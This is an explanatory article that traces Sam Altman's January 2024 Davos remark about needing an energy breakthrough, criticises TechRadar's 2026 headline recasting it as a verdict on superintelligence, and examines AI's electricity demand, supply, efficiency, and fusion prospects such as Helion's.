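# Sam Altman's "no way to get there without a breakthrough", and whether superintelligence needs one

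## What Altman said in 2024 and how it became a 2026 headline

Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough" on 16 January 2024. He was speaking to Brad Stone of Bloomberg in an interview at Bloomberg House in Davos, Switzerland, during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. They were discussing how to power artificial intelligence, and the breakthroughs Altman had in mind were nuclear fusion and much cheaper solar power. On 20 August 2026 the technology site TechRadar put the sentence in a headline and called it "a blunt reality check on the path to superintelligent AI". The remark had nothing to do with AI research, and there is no sign that Altman repeated it in 2026, but someone who saw only the headline could easily conclude that he had just admitted that research was stuck.

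Altman ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019 and co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, according to the biography in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024). The company's best-known product is ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model. This is a program that learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model.

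Compute also needs electricity, because it runs on specialised chips in data centres. *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is funding a green-energy moonshot* (Sloan, 2024), an article for Fortune, reports that in early 2024 the most popular chips from Nvidia, the dominant maker, each drew about 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven. It also reports that Mark Zuckerberg expected Meta alone to own more than 350,000 AI chips by the end of that year. At 1,000 watts each, 350,000 chips running at full power would draw 350 megawatts, excluding cooling.

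Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or beats people across most kinds of intellectual work, though definitions differ. OpenAI's charter, which VentureBeat quoted in its coverage of Davos, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

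### The words in Davos

Altman was interviewed alongside Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, and energy was one of many topics. Bloomberg's podcast page for the conversation, *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anna Makanju Talk AI Expansion, US Politics*, mentions the coming US presidential election and the wide adoption of AI, but not electricity.

Sloan printed the fullest version of the passage three months later. "We still don't appreciate the energy needs" of AI, Altman began. Immediately after the sentence about the breakthrough, he listed what would count as one: "We need [nuclear] fusion", or else "radically cheaper solar [power] plus storage, or something at massive scale". Solar power needs storage because data centres run through the night. Reuters had meanwhile reported one more sentence from Altman: "It motivates us to go invest more in fusion."

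So "there" most naturally means a supply of electricity large enough for what AI will need. Fortune's text has an ellipsis just before the sentence, and the missing words might widen the meaning a little, to the future AI that would use this power. Either way, the breakthroughs Altman went on to name were ways of generating or storing electricity.

*Key statements from OpenAI at WEF Davos*, a Ben's Bites newsletter summary from the time that lightly paraphrases the interview, also ties the breakthrough to energy. In its paraphrase, Altman describes a future with two important currencies, "intelligence" (by which he meant compute) and energy, and says that meeting AI's energy requirements would take a breakthrough, which would also help with climate change.

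Altman's remark is less precise than it sounds. He said there was "no way" to get there without a breakthrough, but he did not say how much electricity AI would need, and Bloomberg's headline was that he did not know. The phrase "something at massive scale" is also vague. His two examples suggest that he meant more than building a huge number of ordinary power plants, but if the phrase includes that, almost any future with much more electricity would meet his condition without a breakthrough.

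### How the press reported it that week

Reporters in January 2024 understood that Altman was talking about energy. Dastin opened the Reuters article *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough* with Altman's view that future AI needs an energy breakthrough because it will consume vastly more power than people have expected. Dastin called climate-friendly sources the "silver lining" in Altman's account and added that Altman also wished the world would embrace nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that powers existing nuclear plants.

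Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says We Still Don’t Know How Much Energy AI Will Need* (2024) put the point a little more narrowly that day, reporting that the demand for electricity requires a breakthrough in clean generation. Altman told Stone that "AI is going to need a lot more energy" and that this would force more investment in technologies to supply it, "none of which are the ones that are burning carbon". That last clause is a bolder prediction than the sentence that became famous.

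Two other outlets followed. Popular Science's headline included the words "Age of AI will require an 'energy breakthrough'", and its sceptical subheading described a future "made possible only by currently unavailable resources". The trade publication Data Center Dynamics relayed the Reuters story and complained, reasonably, that "AI" is a broad label for systems whose needs for computing power differ enormously. The word "energy" appeared in all four outlets' headlines but not in TechRadar's 2026 headline.

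### The TechRadar item

Afifi-Sabet's TechRadar piece, *Quote of the day by OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, is a short opinion column in a running series. Each column comments on a remark, often an old one, by a famous technology figure. The series page, *QOTD*, includes Steve Ballmer's 2007 prediction, made as head of Microsoft, that the iPhone would never win significant market share, and Mark Zuckerberg's view that privacy is no longer a social norm.

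Nine of the ten headlines on that page give the speaker, the quotation, a dash, and then a comment by TechRadar. The comment on Ballmer's quotation, "a staggering misread of the future of consumer devices", is clearly not part of what he said. TechRadar's comment is much harder to distinguish in the Altman headline, because "reality check" reads like a description of what he was doing when he spoke. The headline also gives no date for the remark.

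An item on another of Altman's remarks shows how the same series treats such material. In 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman joked to an interviewer at an Airbnb conference that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime there would be "great companies created with serious machine learning". The headline of TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* keeps both halves of the joke and the quotation marks, but drops "I think" and "sort of", which mark the tone. In the text, Afifi-Sabet says that Altman was joking and gives the occasion. He then calls the joke a "premonition" that has partly come true, citing the soaring value of companies such as Nvidia, and moves on to present-day worries about AI safety.

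Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* describes this joke circulating online without its date and usually without its second half. It advises readers to ask when the speaker said such a quotation, in what context, and what problem it addressed. Altman made the breakthrough remark in January 2024, in an interview that ranged from elections to energy, and he was talking about the supply of electricity.

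Afifi-Sabet's article correctly places the quotation at the Bloomberg event in Davos, says that the topic was energy production, and includes the sentence about investing in fusion. But the headline mentions superintelligence and not energy. The subheading says that fundamental improvements may be some way off, and the opening paragraph reports that many people question whether large language models are a coherent path to AI that rivals human intelligence. A reader who then reaches the quotation has good reason to think that "there" means superintelligence and that "breakthrough" means a new kind of AI. The quotation also joins the two sentences that Reuters printed but omits the one between them, in which Altman named fusion and cheap solar power.

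The doubt about language models is Afifi-Sabet's own addition, as are most of the claims about energy in the rest of the column. Nothing in the reports of the Davos interview ties that doubt to Altman's remark. Afifi-Sabet cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours (945 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2030, about 3% of the world's consumption. He writes that many expect more, that the infrastructure to generate so much does not yet exist, and that lack of power is among the biggest obstacles to scaling up AI models. He names memory chips, optical components and the links between chips as further causes of delay. He ends with his strongest claim, that without "energized land", meaning sites with a power connection, "the chances are slim" that AI can get far beyond its present level.

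That is a different argument from Altman's, though both concern electricity. Afifi-Sabet describes a shortage of power and of sites with power connections. Building more of the familiar kinds of power supply, such as gas turbines, could relieve that shortage, whereas Altman said the familiar kinds would not be enough.

The headline has some basis, because Altman had connected superintelligence with energy eight months before Davos. He told a conference audience that building "the biggest, most capable super intelligent system you can" takes "high amounts of energy" (Mollman, 2023, *Sam Altman is plowing ahead with nuclear fusion*, Fortune). He had a financial interest in saying so, as the main backer of the fusion company Helion. A headline about an energy breakthrough on the path to superintelligence would have stretched the Davos remark, but it would not have been false.

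Calling Altman's remark a "reality check" is harder to defend. NBC Washington reported that in the same conversation with Bloomberg, he said AGI could arrive in the "reasonably close-ish future" and would change the world and people's jobs less than everyone thinks. At another Davos event that week, according to VentureBeat, he called the approach of AGI a "surprisingly continuous thing", with a much better model every year. AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence, so these remarks do not settle what he thought about superintelligence. Still, they fit oddly with a warning that progress had hit a wall. By August 2026 he was more optimistic. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) drew from his interview with TIME an estimate that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December.

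TechRadar could have used more recent remarks by Altman on energy. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, he defended AI's use of resources by pointing out that "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human", and called the claim that ChatGPT uses gallons of water per query "completely untrue, totally insane" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He was responding to critics of AI's consumption, whereas in Davos he had been warning about energy supply.

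### Two claims

The remark and the headline amount to two claims, which need different evidence.

Altman claimed that AI needs an energy breakthrough, meaning a new or radically cheaper way to generate or store electricity, such as working fusion power. The relevant evidence concerns power plants, grids, prices and the growth of data centres. The claim is false if existing technologies, built in larger numbers, can meet the demand at a price AI companies will pay, so showing that AI will use a great deal of electricity is not enough to establish it.

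A reader of TechRadar's headline would conclude that superintelligence needs a research breakthrough, meaning a new idea in how people build or train AI that brings a large gain more of the same would not have brought in practice. Altman did not say this in Davos. The claim is still worth testing, because it could be true even though the headline is misleading, and because people doubted how far language models could go long before this headline appeared. The evidence comes from past advances, what happens as models get larger, and what current systems still cannot do.

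Either claim could be true without the other. Abundant fusion power would not help if today's methods top out below superintelligence, and a new training method might still need more electricity than the grid can deliver. But the claims affect each other through compute. If existing methods can reach superintelligence by scaling up, they will need more electricity as they grow, and Altman's claim becomes more pressing. A research idea that achieved the same result with a tenth of the compute would reduce the demand for power, at least until companies used the freed compute to build larger models. Progress in AI could also affect the supply of power. In the 2023 talk that Mollman reported, Altman said that an AI able to speed up materials science could probably bring fusion "a little bit faster too".

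## Whether AI's demand for electricity needs an energy breakthrough

Altman did not lay out a formal argument in Davos, but what he told Bloomberg that day implies one, with four premises:

1. AI's demand for electricity will grow enormously.
2. Existing sources of electricity cannot meet that demand.
3. More efficient chips and software will not close the gap.
4. Companies will not meet the demand by burning more carbon.

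Altman's argument depends most on the claim that existing sources can't meet demand, because without it even enormous demand would not call for a breakthrough. Efficiency matters because it lowers the demand those sources have to meet. The carbon premise determines which sources count. If it rules out gas and coal, Altman only has to show that solar, wind, hydropower and nuclear fission together fall short; otherwise he has to show that all existing sources do. He was also assuming something about price, since he asked for "radically cheaper" solar power, not just more of it.

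### How much electricity AI uses

The most widely used figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Its April report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), estimated that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of all electricity, and projected 950 terawatt-hours for 2030. By November the agency's figure for 2030 was roughly 1,000, in a scenario based on governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). One gigawatt drawn continuously for a year is 8.76 terawatt-hours, so data centres drew about 55 gigawatts on average in 2025 and, using the November figure, would draw about 114 in 2030.

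Much of that electricity runs ordinary computing, such as websites and stored files, but AI's consumption is growing faster. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, compared with 17% more for all data centres. Spencer and Singh expect consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030, and the total for all data centres to roughly double.

The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company disclosures to estimate how much power AI equipment can draw, not how much energy it uses. Its *AI energy use* gives a world total of about 30 gigawatts for the last quarter of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. That equipment would use 263 terawatt-hours in a year if it always ran at full capacity, but data centres do not always do so, and actual use is lower.

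Altman was right that people underestimated this growth. DatacenterDynamics's report on his remark cited an October 2023 analysis by the researcher Alex de Vries. He estimated that by 2027 Nvidia would ship 1.5 million AI servers a year, and that at full capacity these would use at least 85.4 terawatt-hours annually, or about 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025 is three times as large and came two years sooner, although it covers every maker's chips installed by then, not just one year of Nvidia's shipments.

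Individual sites have grown just as quickly, with the record for a single site doubling every ten months since mid-2024. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the biggest in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI expects about four in five estimates like these to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

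A site that size can run many jobs at once, so training one model may not use all of its capacity. In a 2025 forecast with EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs already drew more than 100 megawatts and that their power demand had been growing 2.2-fold a year. It expected the largest runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

Projections of total demand in 2030 differ considerably. In the Epoch AI guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) wrote that AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues, close to the 114 gigawatts that the IEA expects all the world's data centres to average. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI projects capacity and the IEA projects use. But Spencer and Singh also say that bottlenecks in equipment and chip-making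 have made the more aggressive scenarios less likely. Their projection therefore already accounts for limits on supply, so using it alone to show that supply will be sufficient would be circular. A fair test of Altman's claim must also use Epoch AI's higher projection.

### How the demand compares with new supply

In the IEA's November projection, annual demand rises by about 515 terawatt-hours between 2025 and 2030, which equals about 59 gigawatts of constant supply. Meeting it would take more than 59 gigawatts of capacity, because no power plant runs at full output all year. If solar panels average 15% of their rated output, allowing for nights, clouds and winter, it would take about 390 gigawatts of panels. With nuclear plants that run 90% of the time, it would take about 65 gigawatts, or some 65 large reactors.

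Solar output is growing faster than data-centre demand. IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that solar output will rise by more than 600 terawatt-hours every year to 2030, and all renewable output by about 1,000. One year's growth in solar output would exceed five years' growth in data-centre demand. The solar forecast is for electricity produced, so it already accounts for the hours when panels generate nothing.

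The higher projection does not change the answer much. If the United States reached 100 gigawatts of AI capacity, half the world's total, and all 200 gigawatts ran constantly, AI would use about 1,750 terawatt-hours a year. That is roughly 1,500 more than the AI equipment in place in late 2025 could use at full power. Spread over five years, the increase would be about 300 terawatt-hours a year, or half of the expected annual growth in solar output alone.

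Gas plants can run at any hour, so they suit a data centre better. But an operator that generates its own power needs spare turbines for repairs and sudden swings in load. Spencer and Singh estimate that this spare capacity must equal 30% to 70% of demand, so supplying 59 gigawatts would take 77 to 100 gigawatts of turbines. For a sense of what is possible, China connected 54 gigawatts of coal and gas plants in 2024, plus roughly 356 gigawatts of wind and solar, according to the analyst Caroline Wang in the Delaware Valley Journal. Nuclear fission is the one familiar source that plainly could not supply enough power by itself by 2030, since the world completes only a handful of reactors a year.

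Data centres will share this new electricity with other users. The IEA expects world demand to grow by about 1,100 terawatt-hours a year and reach 33,600 in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Renewable growth alone would not quite cover that annual increase. But data centres account for only about a tenth of it, and most of the rest comes from industry, transport and cooling. If existing technology could not keep up, the whole economy would be affected, and AI would be a fairly small part of the problem.

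The timing of solar power is a more serious difficulty. Ostrovsky points out that today's battery systems discharge after a few hours. A solar farm with that much storage cannot run an isolated data centre through a cloudy week. On a large grid, other plants can fill the gaps, so comparing yearly totals is reasonable for the grid as a whole but misleading for a single site in the desert.

Grids also have a lot of spare capacity for most of the year, because operators build for the few hours when demand is highest. A Duke University report, which the Council on Foreign Relations drew on, estimated that US grids could take on roughly 100 gigawatts of data centres in the near term without new power plants or transmission upgrades. Ostrovsky explains that a similar estimate of 76 gigawatts depends on data centres cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, by partly shutting down at peak times.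 He adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

The increase would still strain the United States, where much of it would occur. A hundred gigawatts is not far below the 120 gigawatts that all US industry used on average in 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, estimated in 2025 that the US AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, and noted that US electricity demand had grown by less than 1% a year for two decades. American utilities are out of practice at building quickly. China's additions show that the technology allows a much faster pace.

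The cost of power does not support Altman's argument either. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the computing equipment. Spencer and Singh calculate that this is five to ten times the cost per kilowatt of a nuclear plant, so building a nuclear plant for every data centre would add only 10% to 20% to a company's construction bill. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, near the bottom of the range for average US prices since 2000, a kilowatt drawn constantly costs about $1,300 a year, or $6,600 over five years, which is roughly a seventh of the data centre's cost per kilowatt. Companies that can afford the chips can afford to pay well above the usual price for power, so they do not need it to be radically cheaper.

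### What has powered the new sites

AI's electricity comes mostly from the grid and natural gas. A grid connection can take years, so companies that want power sooner have put gas turbines beside their data centres. Elon Musk's company xAI used turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. The turbines at xAI's Colossus 1 site in Memphis, Tennessee, reportedly lacked pollution controls. After the turbines were installed, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods.

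Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) describes proposals for AI campuses of several gigawatts whose developers intend to build and run their own power supply, entirely off the grid. Many of these projects may never be finished. Satellite images show land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the US projects planning on-site gas. Spencer and Singh expect on-site gas plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Even if they ran constantly, they would cover between a quarter and a half of the extra demand.

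Altman's prediction that AI's growth would not bring investment in burning carbon has failed. Ostrovsky estimates that data centres got roughly 60% of their energy from nonrenewable sources in 2020 and roughly 65% in 2026, compared with about 57% for the US grid. The IEA now expects data centres' carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 70% by 2030 (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Their electricity use is expected to roughly double over the same period, so emissions per kilowatt-hour should fall somewhat.

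Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, and data-centre companies now have contracts equal to almost half of the sector's current consumption. These contracts pay for a wind or solar farm to produce a certain amount over the year, but they don't ensure that the data centre runs on wind or solar power at any given moment.

The carbon premise could also be a demand instead of a prediction, meaning that AI companies ought not to burn more gas, whatever they are doing now. This strengthens the case for a breakthrough, because it rules out the quickest source of steady power. But the expected growth in solar output would still be large enough, so the remaining question is whether storage and other clean sources could supply power at night. This objection to gas also has less to do with AI than it may seem. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus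 continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres will account for around 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total.

### What holds projects up

Even if the world can generate enough electricity, data centres have trouble getting it, mostly because of long waits for equipment and grid connections. Spencer and Singh give average waits of two to three years for transformers, which convert electricity from one voltage to another, and about five years for gas turbines. In many places a new grid connection takes five to ten years. An AI data centre can go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

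*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. In *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, Morales (2026) described power grids, not chips, as the real bottleneck for the 93 large "AI factories" in the IEA's November outlook, which have about 50 gigawatts of planned capacity. Some at Epoch AI disagree, arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

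This dispute matters less to Altman's claim than it appears to. Even if electricity is the tightest constraint, the main issue in the CSIS analysis is "speed-to-power", meaning how soon a data centre can get a supply. A fusion plant that opened tomorrow would need transformers and a grid connection like any other plant. The magazine Works in Progress makes the point more generally, calling debates over gas, nuclear and solar a distraction from the harder job of delivering power where people need it.

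Some regions are short of power plants as well as cables. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, could not buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet the demand it projected. Wholesale electricity prices there and in neighbouring Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some industry observers instead blame poor forecasting by the grid operator. Relying on gas also carries risks. The war in the Middle East disrupted shipments of liquefied gas through the Strait of Hormuz and pushed gas prices in Asia and Europe to their highest since 2022–23, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. These are good reasons to build more plants of several kinds, but they do not show that a new kind is needed.

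Chip supply would limit the growth of AI even if power were unlimited. In 2025 the bottleneck was packaging, the last stage of manufacture, in which a factory encloses the silicon and connects it to power and cooling. Then memory ran short. Its price rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Analysts cited by Spencer and Singh estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027.

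Local opposition over environmental effects and electricity bills also blocked or delayed 20 US projects, worth an estimated $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025. Cleaner power might soften some of that opposition, so of all these obstacles, this one is perhaps the best practical argument for an energy breakthrough.

### Why efficiency has not reduced demand

Altman's premise about efficiency has held up well so far, even though efficiency has improved very quickly.

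Epoch AI found that leading AI chips did 40% more calculation per unit of energy each year, but the compute used to train the largest models grew much faster, at four- to fivefold a year. Training runs also became longer, which lowered the power needed at any moment by spreading the work out. Dividing 4.5-fold growth in compute by 1.4 for chip efficiency and by about 1.4 for longer runs gives 2.3-fold growth in power, close to the 2.2-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured. Runs cannot keep getting longer at that rate, because a company that spends most of a year training one model risks finding it out of date. The forecast therefore allows power to grow as much as 2.9-fold a year.

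Answering a single question now takes very little energy. A 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model, which Ostrovsky compares to running a microwave oven for ten seconds. An average American household would have to send more than 400 such messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use. Spencer and Singh estimate that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. They also estimate that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text reply would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use.

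But the tasks people ask for also change. Spencer and Singh write that video generation, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes how an agent, an AI system that carries out a job in many steps, breaks a problem into many calls to a model, along with searches and checks, where a chatbot would answer one question. Suppose energy per task falls tenfold in a year, and someone who used to ask a chatbot for advice on a program now has an agent write it, using a thousand times as much energy as a text reply would. That person's request now takes a hundred times as much energy as before.

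Total electricity consumption shows the same pattern. Energy per task fell at least tenfold a year, yet consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025. If the tenfold figure applied to all their work, they did at least fifteen times as much as in 2024. It probably did not apply to all of it, so fifteen is only a rough guide, but use clearly grew faster than energy per task fell.

Prices help explain why. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a task that cost a dollar one year would cost between ten cents and a tenth of a cent the next. Other work it cites found yearly declines of about 3-fold on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another. Prices also depend on competition and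 profit margins, so they are only a loose guide to energy use.

Cheaper AI raises total demand when use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If a task costs a tenth as much and customers run twenty times as many, total spending doubles. Economists call this a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox in the extreme case where efficiency raises total use of a resource. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026. Falling prices could also mean that companies have overbuilt, and Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, treated cheaper tokens, the small chunks of text AI companies charge for, as a worry for investors. If demand stopped keeping pace with efficiency, which has not happened yet, power use would level off and Altman's argument would fail at this premise too.

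### Whether superintelligence needs this power

Most of the figures above include the electricity for a billion people's chatbot conversations, so they do not measure what superintelligence, the subject of TechRadar's headline, would need. A company that only wanted to build one extremely capable system could leave those conversations out. Epoch AI and EPRI estimated in 2025 that AI's power use was split about equally between training, experiments and running models for users. Our World in Data thinks running models probably takes more than training.

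The power for training and experiments is more relevant, because more compute has so far meant better models. Anthropic's 2025 estimate was based on the observation that capabilities "continue to grow predictably" with the compute and energy used in training. If that continues up to superintelligence, the forecast of 4 to 16 gigawatts for a single training run in 2030 gives some idea of the power needed. Even at the top of that range, a year-long run would use 140 terawatt-hours, less than a quarter of one year's expected growth in solar output. Experiments would add to this, since final training runs account for only a minority of AI companies' spending on research computing.

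Supplying so much power in one place would be harder, because the largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts. But a company can divide a training run between sites. Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. In a 2025 report for Epoch AI, Sevilla and Troynikov worked through a design for a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, though they thought companies would probably build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

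AI has improved greatly since Altman spoke in January 2024, without an energy breakthrough. Its electricity came from ordinary power plants, many of them burning gas. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). The group's index of AI capabilities, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI also records that the largest data centre had the computing power of about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips in August 2024 and about 300,000 by June 2025.

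That record doesn't rule out a need for new energy sources later, and Altman gave no date. If the largest training run draws 10 gigawatts in 2030 and its power keeps growing 2.2-fold a year, it will draw about 515 gigawatts in 2035. Over a year, that is about 4,500 terawatt-hours, or 13% of the electricity the IEA expects the world to use in 2030. Supplying that much to one project by 2035 with familiar power plants would be very hard, so Altman's claim starts to look plausible. But the data centres would cost more than $20 trillion at today's $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. Unless computing equipment becomes far cheaper, the company would run out of money long before electricity supply became the limit.

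## The energy sources Altman named

In Davos, Altman named fusion, cheaper solar power with storage and, as Dastin reported, fission. By late 2026, no fusion plant had supplied electricity to a grid. Solar panels with batteries can power a data centre for most of the year, at roughly the price of ordinary industrial electricity. Fission has worked for decades, but new plants are slow and expensive to build. Altman has invested in companies working on each of the three.

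### Fusion and net electricity

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. The products weigh slightly less than the original nuclei, and the missing mass is released as energy. The easiest reaction to achieve combines deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into helium and a neutron.

Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed, which requires extreme heat. Fusion occurs in the sun's core at about 15 million degrees Celsius because gravity squeezes the core. On Earth, sustained commercial power requires at least about 100 million degrees, according to *Sam Altman’s fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature* (Blum, 2026). At that heat the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei, and most designs use magnets to keep it away from the reactor walls.

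Reports of fusion "producing more energy than it uses" often refer only to the plasma. Kirtley, chief executive of the fusion company Helion, distinguishes two measures in *How to make fusion electricity without ignition*. Scientific gain is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy put into the fuel. Engineering gain is the electricity a plant sends to the grid divided by the electricity it uses to run the reaction.

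The two can differ greatly. In December 2022 the US National Ignition Facility fired about 2 megajoules of laser light at a fuel pellet and got about 3 megajoules of fusion energy back. The lasers had drawn around 300 megajoules from the grid, about a hundred times what the fusion released, so the net gain that Fortune reported was true only of the pellet.

Even a plant that works well would lose much of its energy on the way to the grid. *Overview of the Helios Design* (2025) describes a proposed plant whose plasma would release 958 megawatts of fusion power. After turning the heat into electricity with a steam turbine and meeting its own needs, the plant would have 390 megawatts left to sell.

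For Altman's purposes, fusion becomes a breakthrough when many plants reliably deliver net electricity at an acceptable price. One working plant would be a historic achievement, but it would make almost no difference to AI's power supply.

### Helion's machine

Helion, based near Seattle, wants to generate electricity without steam. Its machine fires two plasmas into each other and squeezes them with magnets until fusion begins. The hot plasma then expands and pushes back against the magnetic field, and the changing field drives a current through the surrounding coils. Capacitors, which store and release charge very quickly, collect the electricity for the next pulse. Each pulse lasts less than a millisecond. Kirtley compares the process to regenerative braking in an electric car.

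This method is attractive because it needs much less energy from fusion to break even. Suppose a pulse puts 100 units of energy into the plasma and the machine recovers 95 of them, the recovery rate in Kirtley's example. Fusion has to supply only the missing 5 units before the machine produces a surplus. A steam plant that turns 40% of its heat into electricity would recover only 40 of the 100 units. It would need another 150 units of heat from fusion to break even, and more if its heating equipment wasted any power. Helion could therefore produce net electricity with a scientific gain well below 1.

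The weakness is that small additional losses greatly increase the energy fusion must supply. If the machine recovered 85 of every 100 units instead of the 95 Helion had planned on, fusion would have to supply three times as much.

Fusing deuterium with tritium releases most of the energy in a neutron, which has no charge and so does not push on a magnetic field. Helion ultimately wants to fuse deuterium with helium-3 instead, because the products of that reaction are charged. Helium-3 is rare in nature, so the company plans to make its own by fusing deuterium.

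Helion's seventh prototype, Polaris, is 19 metres long and can store more than 50 megajoules in its capacitors. In February 2026 the company announced that Polaris had reached 150 million degrees, ten times the temperature of the sun's core. The rate of fusion also depends on the plasma's density and how long it holds together. The temperature record also does not show how much electricity Polaris recovered.

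Helion has lowered its goal for Polaris. It originally expected the machine to demonstrate net electricity as early as 2024, as Neuhauser reported in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026). The goal is now to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which requires only that some fusion energy end up as electricity, even if the machine consumes far more than it makes. Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity* explains that the word "net" did not fit the prototype's purpose and was not clear enough. This explanation is weak, since other fusion developers commonly use the term and it describes what a power plant has to do.

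Even the easier goal takes care to demonstrate, because most of the energy returning to the capacitors is energy that Helion put in. Helion's *Measuring electricity production from fusion* describes how engineers run the machine without fuel, then with fuel but no fusion, to learn how much energy the circuit normally loses. Any contribution from fusion should show up as extra energy beyond that baseline.

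Two physicists doubt that Helion's reactors will produce enough fusion energy. Neuhauser reports a 2026 paper by Timothée Nicolas, who concluded that a reactor like Polaris probably would not produce enough to overcome its losses. Nicolas told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he admitted that he is on the pessimistic side about fusion companies generally. Karl Lackner challenged another assumption, that the fuel nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Hot electrons radiate energy away, and containing their pressure takes up magnetic force without adding any fusion.

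Helion replies that its circuits recover energy much more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and that each pulse ends before the nuclei cool. Good measurements from Polaris could settle much of this dispute, but Helion generally publishes less about its research than its competitors do.

### The promise to Microsoft

In 2023 Helion agreed to sell Microsoft electricity from its first commercial plant, starting in 2028. The plant, Orion, is under construction in Malaga, Washington, near a growing Microsoft data-centre campus, and should eventually produce 50 megawatts. That means delivering 50 megajoules of surplus electricity every second, about as much energy as Polaris can store for one pulse.

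In February 2026 Kirtley still said that Helion was on schedule to send its "first electrons to the grid" in 2028. That summer Jackie Siebens, the company's public affairs director, told a conference that "in no universe" would Orion reach 50 megawatts in 2028. Siebens said the Microsoft contract requires the plant to connect to the grid and "begin operations" by the end of 2028, which might mean supplying little or no electricity. By November Helion's target for full power was the end of 2030, according to Heatmap's *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026).

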